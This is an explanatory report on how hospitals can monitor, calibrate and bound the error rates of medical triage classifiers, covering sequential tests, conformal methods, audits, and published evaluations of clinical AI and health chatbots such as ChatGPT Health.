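The proof compares *h* with the rule that has the lowest combined error rate, as in the earlier bound based on divergence. Here the two rules disagree at the second hospital at a rate of at most *s* plus the comparison rule's error rate at the first, so *h*'s error rate at the first hospital no longer appears in the bound. A learner can minimize *s* without new labels. Stavropoulos also proves that, under his criterion, algorithms that use the data only through averages need at least $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ time to learn linear rules from normally distributed records.

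### Monitoring labelled outcomes

Many monitoring tools check only whether the records have changed. In the earlier example with four possible records, suppose the hospital opens a heart unit and the number of patients with chest pain and low blood pressure doubles. A test on the records will eventually raise an alarm, although the triage rule's error rate barely changes and its sensitivity rises from 96% to 97%. Now suppose a new illness resembles a minor injury, raising the number of urgent patients in that group of 8,000 from 20 to 100. Sensitivity falls to 83%, but the test has nothing to detect because the records are the same as before.

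*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends testing whether the error rate itself has risen. It also requires that continuous checking not increase the rate of false alarms. A hospital that runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its system never changes.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. A simple one works like a series of bets against the claim that the system misses at most 1% of emergencies. The hospital starts with an imaginary fund of 1, which it multiplies by 5 whenever the system misses an emergency and by 0.95/0.99 whenever it catches one. If the miss rate is exactly 1%, the fund's expected value stays the same, because 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1. A theorem about fair games implies that the fund then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching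 20, however long the hospital continues. If the hospital raises an alarm when the fund reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore also at most 5%.

If the miss rate is 5% from the start, the alarm comes after 73 to 112 emergencies on average. It comes later if the system worked well at first, because the fund will have shrunk. Tests based on the average error rate since monitoring began have a similar delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this average, called the running risk. If a system misses 5 of its first 1,000 emergencies and 5% of those that follow, its running miss rate reaches 1% only after 125 more emergencies.

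*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents an alarm for rising errors that uses only the records of current patients. Such an alarm can work when the records change as errors rise, but the two-worlds argument shows that it cannot detect every harmful change.

### Adjusting to errors as they occur

A hospital can also correct the system continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, modify conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels. Instead of a fixed error level α, the method uses a level $\alpha_t$ for patient *t*. Once the true label is known, it sets

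$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise. An error makes the next set more cautious, and a correct set makes it slightly less so. With a target of 5%, one error cancels the effect of 19 correct sets.

After *T* patients, the share of errors satisfies

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

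for every possible sequence of patients. The proof takes two steps. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method returns every label, so it makes no error and the level rises again. Similarly, a level above 1 produces an empty set, which is an error and lowers the level. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But the total change in the level is γ times the difference between the expected and actual numbers of errors, so that difference has to stay small as well.

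Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With a 5% target and a starting level of 5%, the margin is 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 patients and 19 points after 1,000. They tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, and it stayed close to its target on all of them. A fixed level failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

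The guarantee applies only over the long run, not to any particular day. In this example, the number of errors can exceed 5% of patients by up to 191, and the excess errors could all fall in the first days of an epidemic. Even a useless method can meet the long-run target, by returning both labels for 19 of every 20 patients and neither label for the other. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods, but assumes that error rates vary smoothly with the level. A variant in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises earlier predictions to adapt faster, and keeps the long-run guarantee. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much additional error results from requiring a method to meet the target on every sequence.

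### Missing outcomes for cleared patients

All these methods need the true label, but in medicine the recorded label often depends on the classifier's output. A patient classified as urgent gets blood tests, a scan and a doctor's attention, while one classified as non-urgent may go home with painkillers. A later review of the chart cannot reveal a heart attack that nobody tested for. The hospital is therefore least likely to record the most serious errors, in which an urgent patient is classified as non-urgent.

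The classifier in the first section catches 450 of 500 emergencies and clears the other 50. Suppose the hospital learns of only 10 of those 50, because those patients come back. The classifier's recorded sensitivity is then 450 out of 460, or 98%, when the true figure is 90%. If the classifier deteriorates and misses 100 of the 500, and the hospital again learns of one in five, recorded sensitivity is still 400 out of 420, or 95%, although the true figure has fallen to 80%.

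Adaptive conformal inference can make the problem worse if the hospital records unknown outcomes as correct, because each hidden miss then makes the system less cautious. If the hospital learned of only one miss in five, a system that held the recorded miss rate at 1% would allow a true miss rate of nearly 5%.

Random audits solve this problem. The hospital gives a random sample of the cleared patients the definitive test, or follows them up until their diagnosis is clear. If it audits 10% of them, each missed emergency has a 10% chance of being found, so multiplying the number found by ten estimates the total. In the example, the hospital would audit 765 patients and expect to find 5 of the 50 missed emergencies. If it finds 5, the binomial bound gives 95% confidence that it missed at most about 105 emergencies, so sensitivity was at least 81%.

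The selection has to be random, because doctors choosing whom to recheck would tend to choose patients who look ill, and the results would not represent the others. Patients who drop out cause a similar problem. If the hospital cannot trace 20 of the 765, the worst case is that all 20 were emergencies. The estimated number of missed emergencies would then be 250 instead of 50, and the estimated sensitivity would be 64%.

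The chance of an audit can differ between patients, as long as it is known and never zero. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed emergencies are among 650 patients whose scores were close to the threshold. The hospital could audit half of these patients and 5% of the other 7,000, counting each miss found in the first group as 2 and each miss found in the second as 20. This takes only 675 audits, and the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 21 to 15. The 5% audit is still necessary because a new illness could cause misses among patients whom the classifier clears with confidence.

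For a given guarantee, a hospital has to check about the same number of cleared patients whether it audits a sample of them or checks everybody. To show a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, a hospital that checks everybody needs about 6,000 arrivals without a miss, about 4,500 of them cleared patients. With a 10% audit, it needs about 60,000 arrivals and again checks about 4,500 cleared patients. Auditing lets the hospital spread the work over a longer period and keep checking for as long as the system is in use.

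The audited patients can also supply the labels for a sequential test. If the share of emergencies among cleared patients rises from 0.65% to 2%, a betting test designed for this change raises an alarm after an average of 330 to 450 audits, provided its fund starts at the time of the change. With a 10% audit, that takes 4,300 to 5,900 arrivals. To use adaptive conformal inference, the hospital can select patients at random from all arrivals, whatever label the system gave them, and update the level only after those patients. The long-run guarantee then applies to the selected patients, and because the selection is random, the error rate among the others will be close to theirs. But if one patient in ten is selected, the system takes about ten times as many arrivals to adapt.

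## Which error rates can a medical triage system be guaranteed to meet?

With enough labelled cases from its own patients, a hospital can simultaneously guarantee limits on the rates of missed emergencies, urgent patients among those the system clears, flags and abstentions. If the system can abstain on patients it is uncertain about, it can also meet targets that the classifier could not meet on all patients. The hospital has to choose carefully which rates to limit, because a system can meet a strict limit on one and do badly on another.

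### Sensitivity and predictive values

A patient having an emergency needs the system to have high sensitivity. A doctor deciding whether to send a cleared patient home needs to know the negative predictive value (NPV), because the doctor knows the system's label but not the diagnosis. Staff use the positive predictive value (PPV) to judge how seriously to take a flag.

If only the share of urgent patients changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the predictive values do not. If π is the share of patients who are urgent, the share of cleared patients who are urgent is

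$$1-\mathrm{NPV}=\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity})}{\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity})+(1-\pi)\,\text{specificity}}.$$

The table applies this to a system with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%.

| Share of patients who are urgent | Urgent patients per 1,000 cleared | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 5% |
| 5% | 3.3 | 20% |
| 20% | 15.4 | 54% |

A vendor who measured the NPV at a quiet clinic therefore cannot promise the same NPV to a trauma centre.

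A high NPV is also easy to reach when emergencies are rare. If 5% of patients are urgent, a system that clears patients by lottery has an NPV of 95%. To convert an NPV into a share of missed emergencies, the hospital also needs the share *c* of all patients whom the system clears:

$$\text{share of emergencies missed}=(1-\mathrm{NPV})\cdot\frac{c}{\pi}.$$

If the system clears 70% of patients and 5% of all patients are urgent, it can miss 14% of urgent patients and still have a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99%. To miss at most 1% of them, it needs an NPV of about 99.93%.

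### How abstention lowers the error rate

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may abstain. Researchers judge them by how often they abstain and how often they are wrong on the cases they answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a classic rule by C. K. Chow, in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and an abstention carries a fixed penalty in between. If the true probabilities are known, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

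In the earlier example with four possible records, the most accurate label is wrong for 20% of patients with chest pain and low blood pressure, 10% of those with chest pain and normal vital signs, 20% of those with fever and a fast heart rate, and 0.25% of those with minor injuries. If the system labels every patient, its error rate is 3.2%. If an abstention counts as 0.15 of an error, the system leaves the two 20% groups to doctors, so it abstains on 10% of patients and is wrong for about 1.3% of the rest. If an abstention counts as 0.05 of an error, the system labels only patients with minor injuries, so it abstains on 20% of patients and is wrong for 0.25% of the rest.

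Real hospitals do not know these probabilities. They have a score from a classifier and must decide how high or low it has to be before the system answers. A stricter threshold can raise the error rate. If a system gives 100 answers with 5 errors, and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct answers, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

Developers can also account for abstention during training. *TRUST* (2026), a method for dismissing low-risk cases in breast cancer screening, updates the dismissal threshold throughout training and uses it to guide how the classifier learns. The hospital would still have to check the finished system on separate cases.

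### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

The obvious way to choose a threshold is to try many on the calibration set and take the one with the fewest abstentions whose observed error rate meets the target. This tends to pick a threshold that was lucky on those cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a method that allows for this luck:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
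2. For each candidate, count the calibration cases that the system would answer and the errors among them, then calculate the binomial upper bound on the error rate.
3. Keep the candidates whose bound meets the target. With *N* candidates and a permitted failure probability of δ, calculate each bound with a failure probability of δ/*N*.
4. Use any candidate that remains, such as the one with the fewest abstentions.

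With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining candidate truly meets the target. The hospital can therefore use the same data to choose among them.

A longer list of candidates requires more data, for example when a developer tests many versions of a classifier. With 100 candidates, showing that an error rate is below 5% at 95% confidence takes 149 answered cases without an error, instead of 59 for a single candidate.

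The hospital can avoid this correction by testing the candidates in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first failure. It then keeps a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a version that begins with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the bound exceeds the target. However, the system answers very few cases at the strictest thresholds, so the first test may fail for lack of data.

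The guarantee assumes independent cases from one population. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bounds the average risk. It analyses the rule of choosing the lowest threshold whose observed risk meets the target, and derives the bound from how little one extra case changes the result.

### Conformal triage for head CT scans

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) used Learn then Test to sort head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. An existing model scores each scan for bleeding and other major abnormalities. Scans above an upper threshold form a high-risk group, scans below a lower threshold form a low-risk group, and the system abstains on the rest.

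The method lowers the upper threshold step by step for as long as the binomial bound shows that the high-risk group meets its target PPV. It raises the lower threshold in the same way for the target NPV. Each search can fail, so a user who wants 95% confidence that both guarantees hold has to run each search at 97.5%. The preprint leaves this correction optional.

The researchers had two sets of consecutive exams. A neuroradiologist with more than 30 years' experience closely reviewed all 827 exams in the first set. The second set contained 9,122 routine exams. A program extracted their labels from the text of radiology reports, and a senior neuroradiologist checked the labels. The researchers used 3,000 of the routine exams to fit and calibrate the system.

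In the main result, false positives fell from 233 to 8, with abstention on 14% of exams. False positives made up 45% of the exams that the original model flagged at an NPV of 95%, and 5% of those flagged after calibration. These percentages imply that correctly flagged abnormal exams also fell, from about 285 to about 150. The other 135 or so must have moved to the undecided or low-risk group.

The table compares thresholds that a neuroradiologist had set by hand with two versions of the method, both with targets of 95% for PPV and NPV. The versions differ in how they combine the scores of a scan's slices into one number.

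| Method | Exams | PPV | NPV | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set by hand | Closely reviewed | 92% | 94% | 17% |
| Thresholds set by hand | Routine | 70% | 96% | 14% |
| Calibrated, logistic regression | Closely reviewed | 100% | 89.3% | 13.9% |
| Calibrated, logistic regression | Routine | 100% | 94.7% | 8.3% |
| Calibrated, simple thresholding | Closely reviewed | 100% | 94.2% | 28.9% |
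| Calibrated, simple thresholding | Routine | 100% | 96.3% | 22.5% |

The PPV of the hand-set thresholds dropped from 92% to 70% between the two datasets, and calibration corrected this. But the NPV guarantee failed on the closely reviewed exams, where about 107 of every 1,000 exams in logistic regression's low-risk group were abnormal and the target was at most 50. In the preprint's results, the logistic version has an abstention rate of 14% only on these exams, at two settings of the targets, and its NPV was below target in both.

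Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the calibration data contained more negatives than the closely reviewed set, where reviewers were less likely to overlook an abnormality. If a scan's report missed a small bleed, a "low risk" prediction counts as correct during calibration but as an error under closer review. The guarantee applied to errors measured against the routine labels, so it did not extend to a stricter reference standard.

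The preprint also states its goal in two different ways. The text promises a high PPV and NPV, while the formulas limit the false positive and false negative rates among the exams the system answers. Suppose that a triage system handles 10,000 arrivals as follows:

| System's answer | Patients | Truly urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent | 7,000 | 35 |
| Urgent | 1,000 | 215 |
| Undecided | 2,000 | 250 |

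Only 0.5% of the cleared patients are urgent, so the NPV is 99.5%. The false negative rate in the formula is 35 of the 250 urgent patients who received an answer, or 14%. If doctors recognize every emergency in the undecided group, the hospital misses 35 of 500 emergencies, or 7%. The algorithm calculates error rates within the high-risk and low-risk groups, so it controls the predictive values, as stated in the text. A hospital that relied on the formulas would wrongly think it had a limit on missed emergencies.

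The printed formula for the binomial bound also uses the wrong number of trials. It counts all the calibration exams, but it should count only those beyond the threshold, as *A Gentle Introduction* does. With 10 errors among 200 flagged exams, the correct 95% bound is about 8%, but treating the 5% error rate as coming from 3,000 exams gives about 6%. If the researchers' program also counts all the exams, its bounds are too low. This could help explain why the NPV was slightly below 95% even on the routine exams with logistic regression.

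The work appeared on the preprint server medRxiv in February 2024 and does not seem to have a peer-reviewed version. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still cited it as a preprint in May 2026.

### Silencing alarms in intensive care

Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. In a public collection of 5,037 such alarms from three US hospitals, experts judged 71% to be false. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) used Learn then Test to decide which alarms to silence, keep or defer for review. They required 95% confidence that at most 5% of silenced alarms were genuine.

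On a test set of 482 alarms, the best system tested silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones, averaged over three training runs. The worst run silenced 256 of the 345 false alarms and 3 of the 137 genuine ones. The test was retrospective, and the system is not connected to real monitors.

Like an NPV, the 5% limit concerns only the alarms that the system silences, and it caps the share of them that are genuine. In a second set of experiments, with 15 training runs in total, the system met a 5% limit while silencing 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms, or 2.4%. It also met a 10% limit, but silenced 690 of the genuine alarms, or 16%, because it silenced many more alarms in total.

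Syed and Yasaei also tested how the number of candidate thresholds affects certification. One version of their system combined the alarm score with a score for signal quality, which gave 885 candidate pairs of thresholds. When they chose the thresholds on one part of the calibration data and certified them on another, only 1 of 15 runs was certified at the 5% limit, compared with 7 runs when they used 30 candidates for the alarm score alone. When they skipped statistical bounds and took the largest threshold whose observed rate met the limit, the system exceeded 5% on new alarms in two thirds of runs. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order did not help, because the smallest threshold usually silenced nothing and the search stopped there.

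The error rate was higher than average for some groups of patients. Of the 213 alarms that the system silenced when there was no usable pulse signal, 16 were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of the 6,133 it silenced when all signals were present (2.9%).

The binomial bound also treats the alarms as independent, although the 5,037 alarms came from only 2,260 recordings. Syed and Yasaei found that an approximate correction for this did not change which thresholds passed, but the data do not identify patients, so they could not check whether any patient had more than one recording. Dependence had a large effect in *PathoSafe*, a study of automated microscopy, where a guarantee that counted each cell as an independent case held in only 20% of repeated splits of the data. Treating each slide as one case instead gave a valid but much looser bound.

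### Meeting a target without being useful

A triage system may meet a conformal guarantee that its answer includes the true label for, say, 90% of patients and still make serious errors among the patients it releases. Li and colleagues studied a model that predicts which lung cancer patients will die within two years. They applied it to 123 patients, 28 of whom had died, and repeatedly divided them into three groups: 31 to adjust the scores to the lower death rate, 31 to calibrate the thresholds and 61 to test the result.

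Without the adjustment, the version based on clinical data sent every patient to human review. The adjustment lowered the review rate to 42.5%, but the system then released 39% of the patients who later died. The share of answers that included the true outcome hardly changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.0%.

Calibrating separately for patients who died reduced the share released to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of all patients to review. At a 10% error rate, the method needs at least nine deaths in the calibration set before it can release anybody, but a set of 31 patients included about seven on average. In an emergency department where 5% of patients are urgent, a set that size would include one or two urgent patients.

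The definite answers can also be inaccurate when there are few of them. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) came close to its 90% target, but 72.7% of its answers included both possible outcomes. Those answers could not be wrong, so all the errors were among the other 27.3%, which implies that more than a third of the definite answers were wrong. The paper recommends reporting the accuracy of definite answers and the abstention rate alongside the overall figure.

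Other studies have had mixed results in meeting the overall target. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* met its targets on two datasets when it classified lung tumours into two types, counting an answer with both types as an abstention. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reached 94.2% against a target of 95%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* transferred a pancreatic cancer classifier between groups of patients, and its four conformal methods reached only 78% to 85% against a target of 95%. The paper attributes the shortfall to differences between the groups. One of the four methods included a correction for covariate shift but did no better than the same method without the correction.

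### What happens to undecided patients?

An abstention prevents an error only if a person then gets the case right in time. In the example with 10,000 arrivals, 250 of the 2,000 undecided patients (12.5%) are urgent. That rate is two and a half times the average, so these patients should be seen before most others. If doctors fail to recognize 10% of the urgent cases among them, the hospital misses 25 patients in addition to the 35 that the system cleared.

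A queue can cause the same harm without any mistaken diagnosis. *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact* (Baruah and Rathore, 2026) reports that radiologists typically read scans in the order they arrive, even when some are much more urgent than others. A scan that the classifier leaves undecided then waits behind routine ones that arrived earlier.

The hospital also needs enough staff. If 110 patients arrive each day and the system abstains on 20%, doctors have 22 extra cases to assess. During an outbreak of an unfamiliar illness, a cautious system might abstain on 60%, leaving 66 cases a day for doctors who are already busy. The system could still meet its error limit while patients wait too long. Li and colleagues therefore count both flagged and undecided patients as work for staff, and only released patients as work saved.

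### A complete guarantee for the hospital

The vendor in the first section claimed that its system "misses fewer than 1% of emergencies". A version of the claim that the hospital could test and rely on might read:

Version 3.2 of the triage classifier labels patients "urgent", "non-urgent" or "undecided". The vendor fixed the classifier and its two thresholds before the hospital tested them on the first visit of each of the 20,000 adults who came to its emergency department between 1 March and 31 August 2026. Two senior doctors, who did not know the classifier's answer, decided from each patient's chart and 30 days of follow-up whether the patient had been urgent, and a third doctor settled disagreements. No patient was lost to follow-up. The hospital has 95% confidence that all four of these statements are true: the classifier labels fewer than 1% of urgent patients non-urgent, fewer than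 1 in 1,000 of the patients it labels non-urgent are urgent, it labels fewer than 11% of all patients urgent, and it leaves fewer than 21% of all patients undecided. These limits apply to first visits by adults from the same population, with the same version, thresholds and method of recording vital signs. They are averages over patients and may not hold for a particular age group or diagnosis. A doctor assesses every undecided patient, and the limits do not include the doctor's errors or delays.

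Suppose the test included 1,000 urgent patients, and the system labelled 14,000 patients non-urgent, 2,000 urgent and 4,000 undecided. The first limit then allows at most four urgent patients among the 14,000, because with five the hospital could not show a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Four misses are also few enough to show that the system meets the second limit. The third and fourth limits rule out a system that avoids misses by labelling everybody urgent or undecided.

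The hospital does not need a stricter confidence level for each limit, provided it sets all four limits before the test and issues the statement only if all four pass. If the system violates any limit, the hospital can issue the statement only if that limit passes its test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Learn then Test* uses the same argument to control several risks at once. Conformal triage needs its correction because it searches for two thresholds separately, and either search can go wrong.

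Counting only first visits prevents one patient with many similar visits from distorting the result, but the guarantee then doesn't cover repeat visits. The doctors also have to judge all 20,000 cases, including the 14,000 the system cleared, unless the hospital uses random audits over a longer period.

Some classifiers cannot meet these limits at any threshold. If nurses recorded only the four kinds of record in the earlier example, minor injuries would be the safest group to clear, but its 8,000 patients include 20 of the 500 emergencies. To miss fewer than 1% of emergencies, a system using those records would have to clear fewer than 2,000 of every 10,000 patients. The four limits together require it to clear more than 6,800, so the hospital would first have to collect better information about each patient.

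## How have triage systems performed, and what do regulators require?

Triage systems have done well in some studies and badly in others, and none of these studies gives an error rate that another hospital could rely on. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require developers to provide evidence of performance, but their general rules set no maximum error rate.

### Testing ChatGPT Health on written cases

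OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by presenting each of the 60 cases in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance.

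The chatbot was prompted to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients who could safely have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

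All 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios. The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a supplementary test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged the patient in none of 128 responses. The under-triage rate across both tests is 17%. A binomial confidence interval for the first test's 33 out of 64 runs from about 39% to 64%, but it treats the responses as 64 independent patients, when they were 16 variations on each of four written cases.

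In cases with two acceptable answers, misleading remarks raised the share of responses in which the recommendation shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the shifted answers were still acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to exclude an under-triage rate 14 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white ones.

The researchers also tested whether seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts triggered a banner linking to a US crisis line. In one scenario, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when this scenario gave only symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal laboratory results.

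The study shows that the banner was erratic, but it used so few scenarios that it is weak evidence that the banner generally favoured lower-risk patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, with the banner appearing more reliably for patients who had not identified a method than for those who had. The counts in the study's supplement are less clear. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses about patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 about those with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 about the patient with passive thoughts, who was at the lowest risk.

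### OpenAI's response and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) said a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognizing when a person may need urgent care. Physicians who compared responses found it missed warning signs or referrals less often than older models and physicians did. The announcement gives no under-triage rate for emergencies.

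*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on the same 60 cases, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 8 of 48 responses (17%). The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely. With the rewritten cases but a required one-letter answer, it was 21%.

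In free text, the models typically told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The AI models judging the answers had to fit this advice into one of the four levels and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". The effect was reversed in a separate asthma case, where one model recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Because each format produced new answers, the experiment cannot separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately, so part of the original 51.6% may depend on a disputed label.

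*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases that an AI model wrote and a psychiatrist checked. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots with questions about breathing problems.

| Test | Systems | High-risk cases under-triaged |
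|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, four textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0 of 128 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis, original prompt | Six models | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, psychiatric emergencies | 15 chatbots | 23 of 415 (5.5%) |
| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
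| Respiratory questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Respiratory questions | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The differences between rows do not show that chatbots improved during 2026, because the cases differ too. In the psychiatric test, 97% of errors were overestimates of urgency, which helps to explain the low rate of missed emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9% for that rate, allowing for the fact that the 15 chatbots answered the same cases. Treating the responses as independent would give about 3.5% to 8.2%. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 under-triaged responses, so a system that abstained when its stated confidence was low would have caught none of them.

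### Why scripted cases do not give an error rate for real users

The writers of a test choose its cases instead of drawing them from a population of real patients. If $w_i$ is the share of real emergencies of kind *i* and $u_i$ is the system's under-triage rate for that kind, then

$$\text{under-triage rate}=\sum_i w_i\,u_i .$$

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 87.5% of the asthma responses, 15.6% of the ketoacidosis responses and none of the textbook emergencies. The overall under-triage rate is 51.6% for an equal mix of asthma and ketoacidosis, but it would be about 5% if each made up 5% of emergencies and the other 90% resembled the textbook cases. The test doesn't show which mix is closer to the real one.

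The mix of cases also affects overall accuracy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. A rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% across all 50 cases, but only 5% in the hospital from the earlier examples.

Even for one illness, the error rate on written cases may differ from the rate on real conversations. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with one of three chatbots or with any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition less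 than 34.5% of the time and the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the people who chose their own source. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave incomplete or wrong information and that the chatbots sometimes misled them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from this research that their clean written cases were, if anything, too easy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real patient can also answer questions, which the test did not allow. Neither argument establishes whether current products do better or worse with real patients than on written cases. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the participants acted out ten scenarios rather than seeking help for their own symptoms.

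To bound the rate for real users, researchers would need a random sample of actual conversations and a reliable diagnosis for each person. This is harder than auditing the patients a hospital has cleared, because a chatbot company usually doesn't learn what happened after the conversation.

### Checking a predictor at another hospital

External validation means testing a finished predictor on patients from a place that did not supply its training data. The best-known case involves a model that the medical records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of US hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

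At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. Its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients without an alert who did not develop sepsis, was 95%, compared with 93% if patients had been cleared at random. Its AUC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, and random scoring gives 0.5.

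The study included so many cases that the margin of sampling error on the sensitivity is only about two percentage points. This tight bound applies only to the version, threshold and hospital studied.

In 2024, a second Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model's performance also depended on when it made its predictions. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and close to 0.5 for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model may therefore have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Epic has since released a revised version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data, so the old figures do not bound the new version's error rate either.

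Other systems have done better in external tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five services of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. These sensitivities look low partly because the study counted cancers diagnosed during 39 months of follow-up after the scan.

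The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases without letting it affect care. They found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold. A silent trial like this lets a hospital find such problems before patients are at risk, but it doesn't show how staff will respond to the system's answers.

A software update can also change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening detected, and the older version to 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%.

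### Studies in emergency departments

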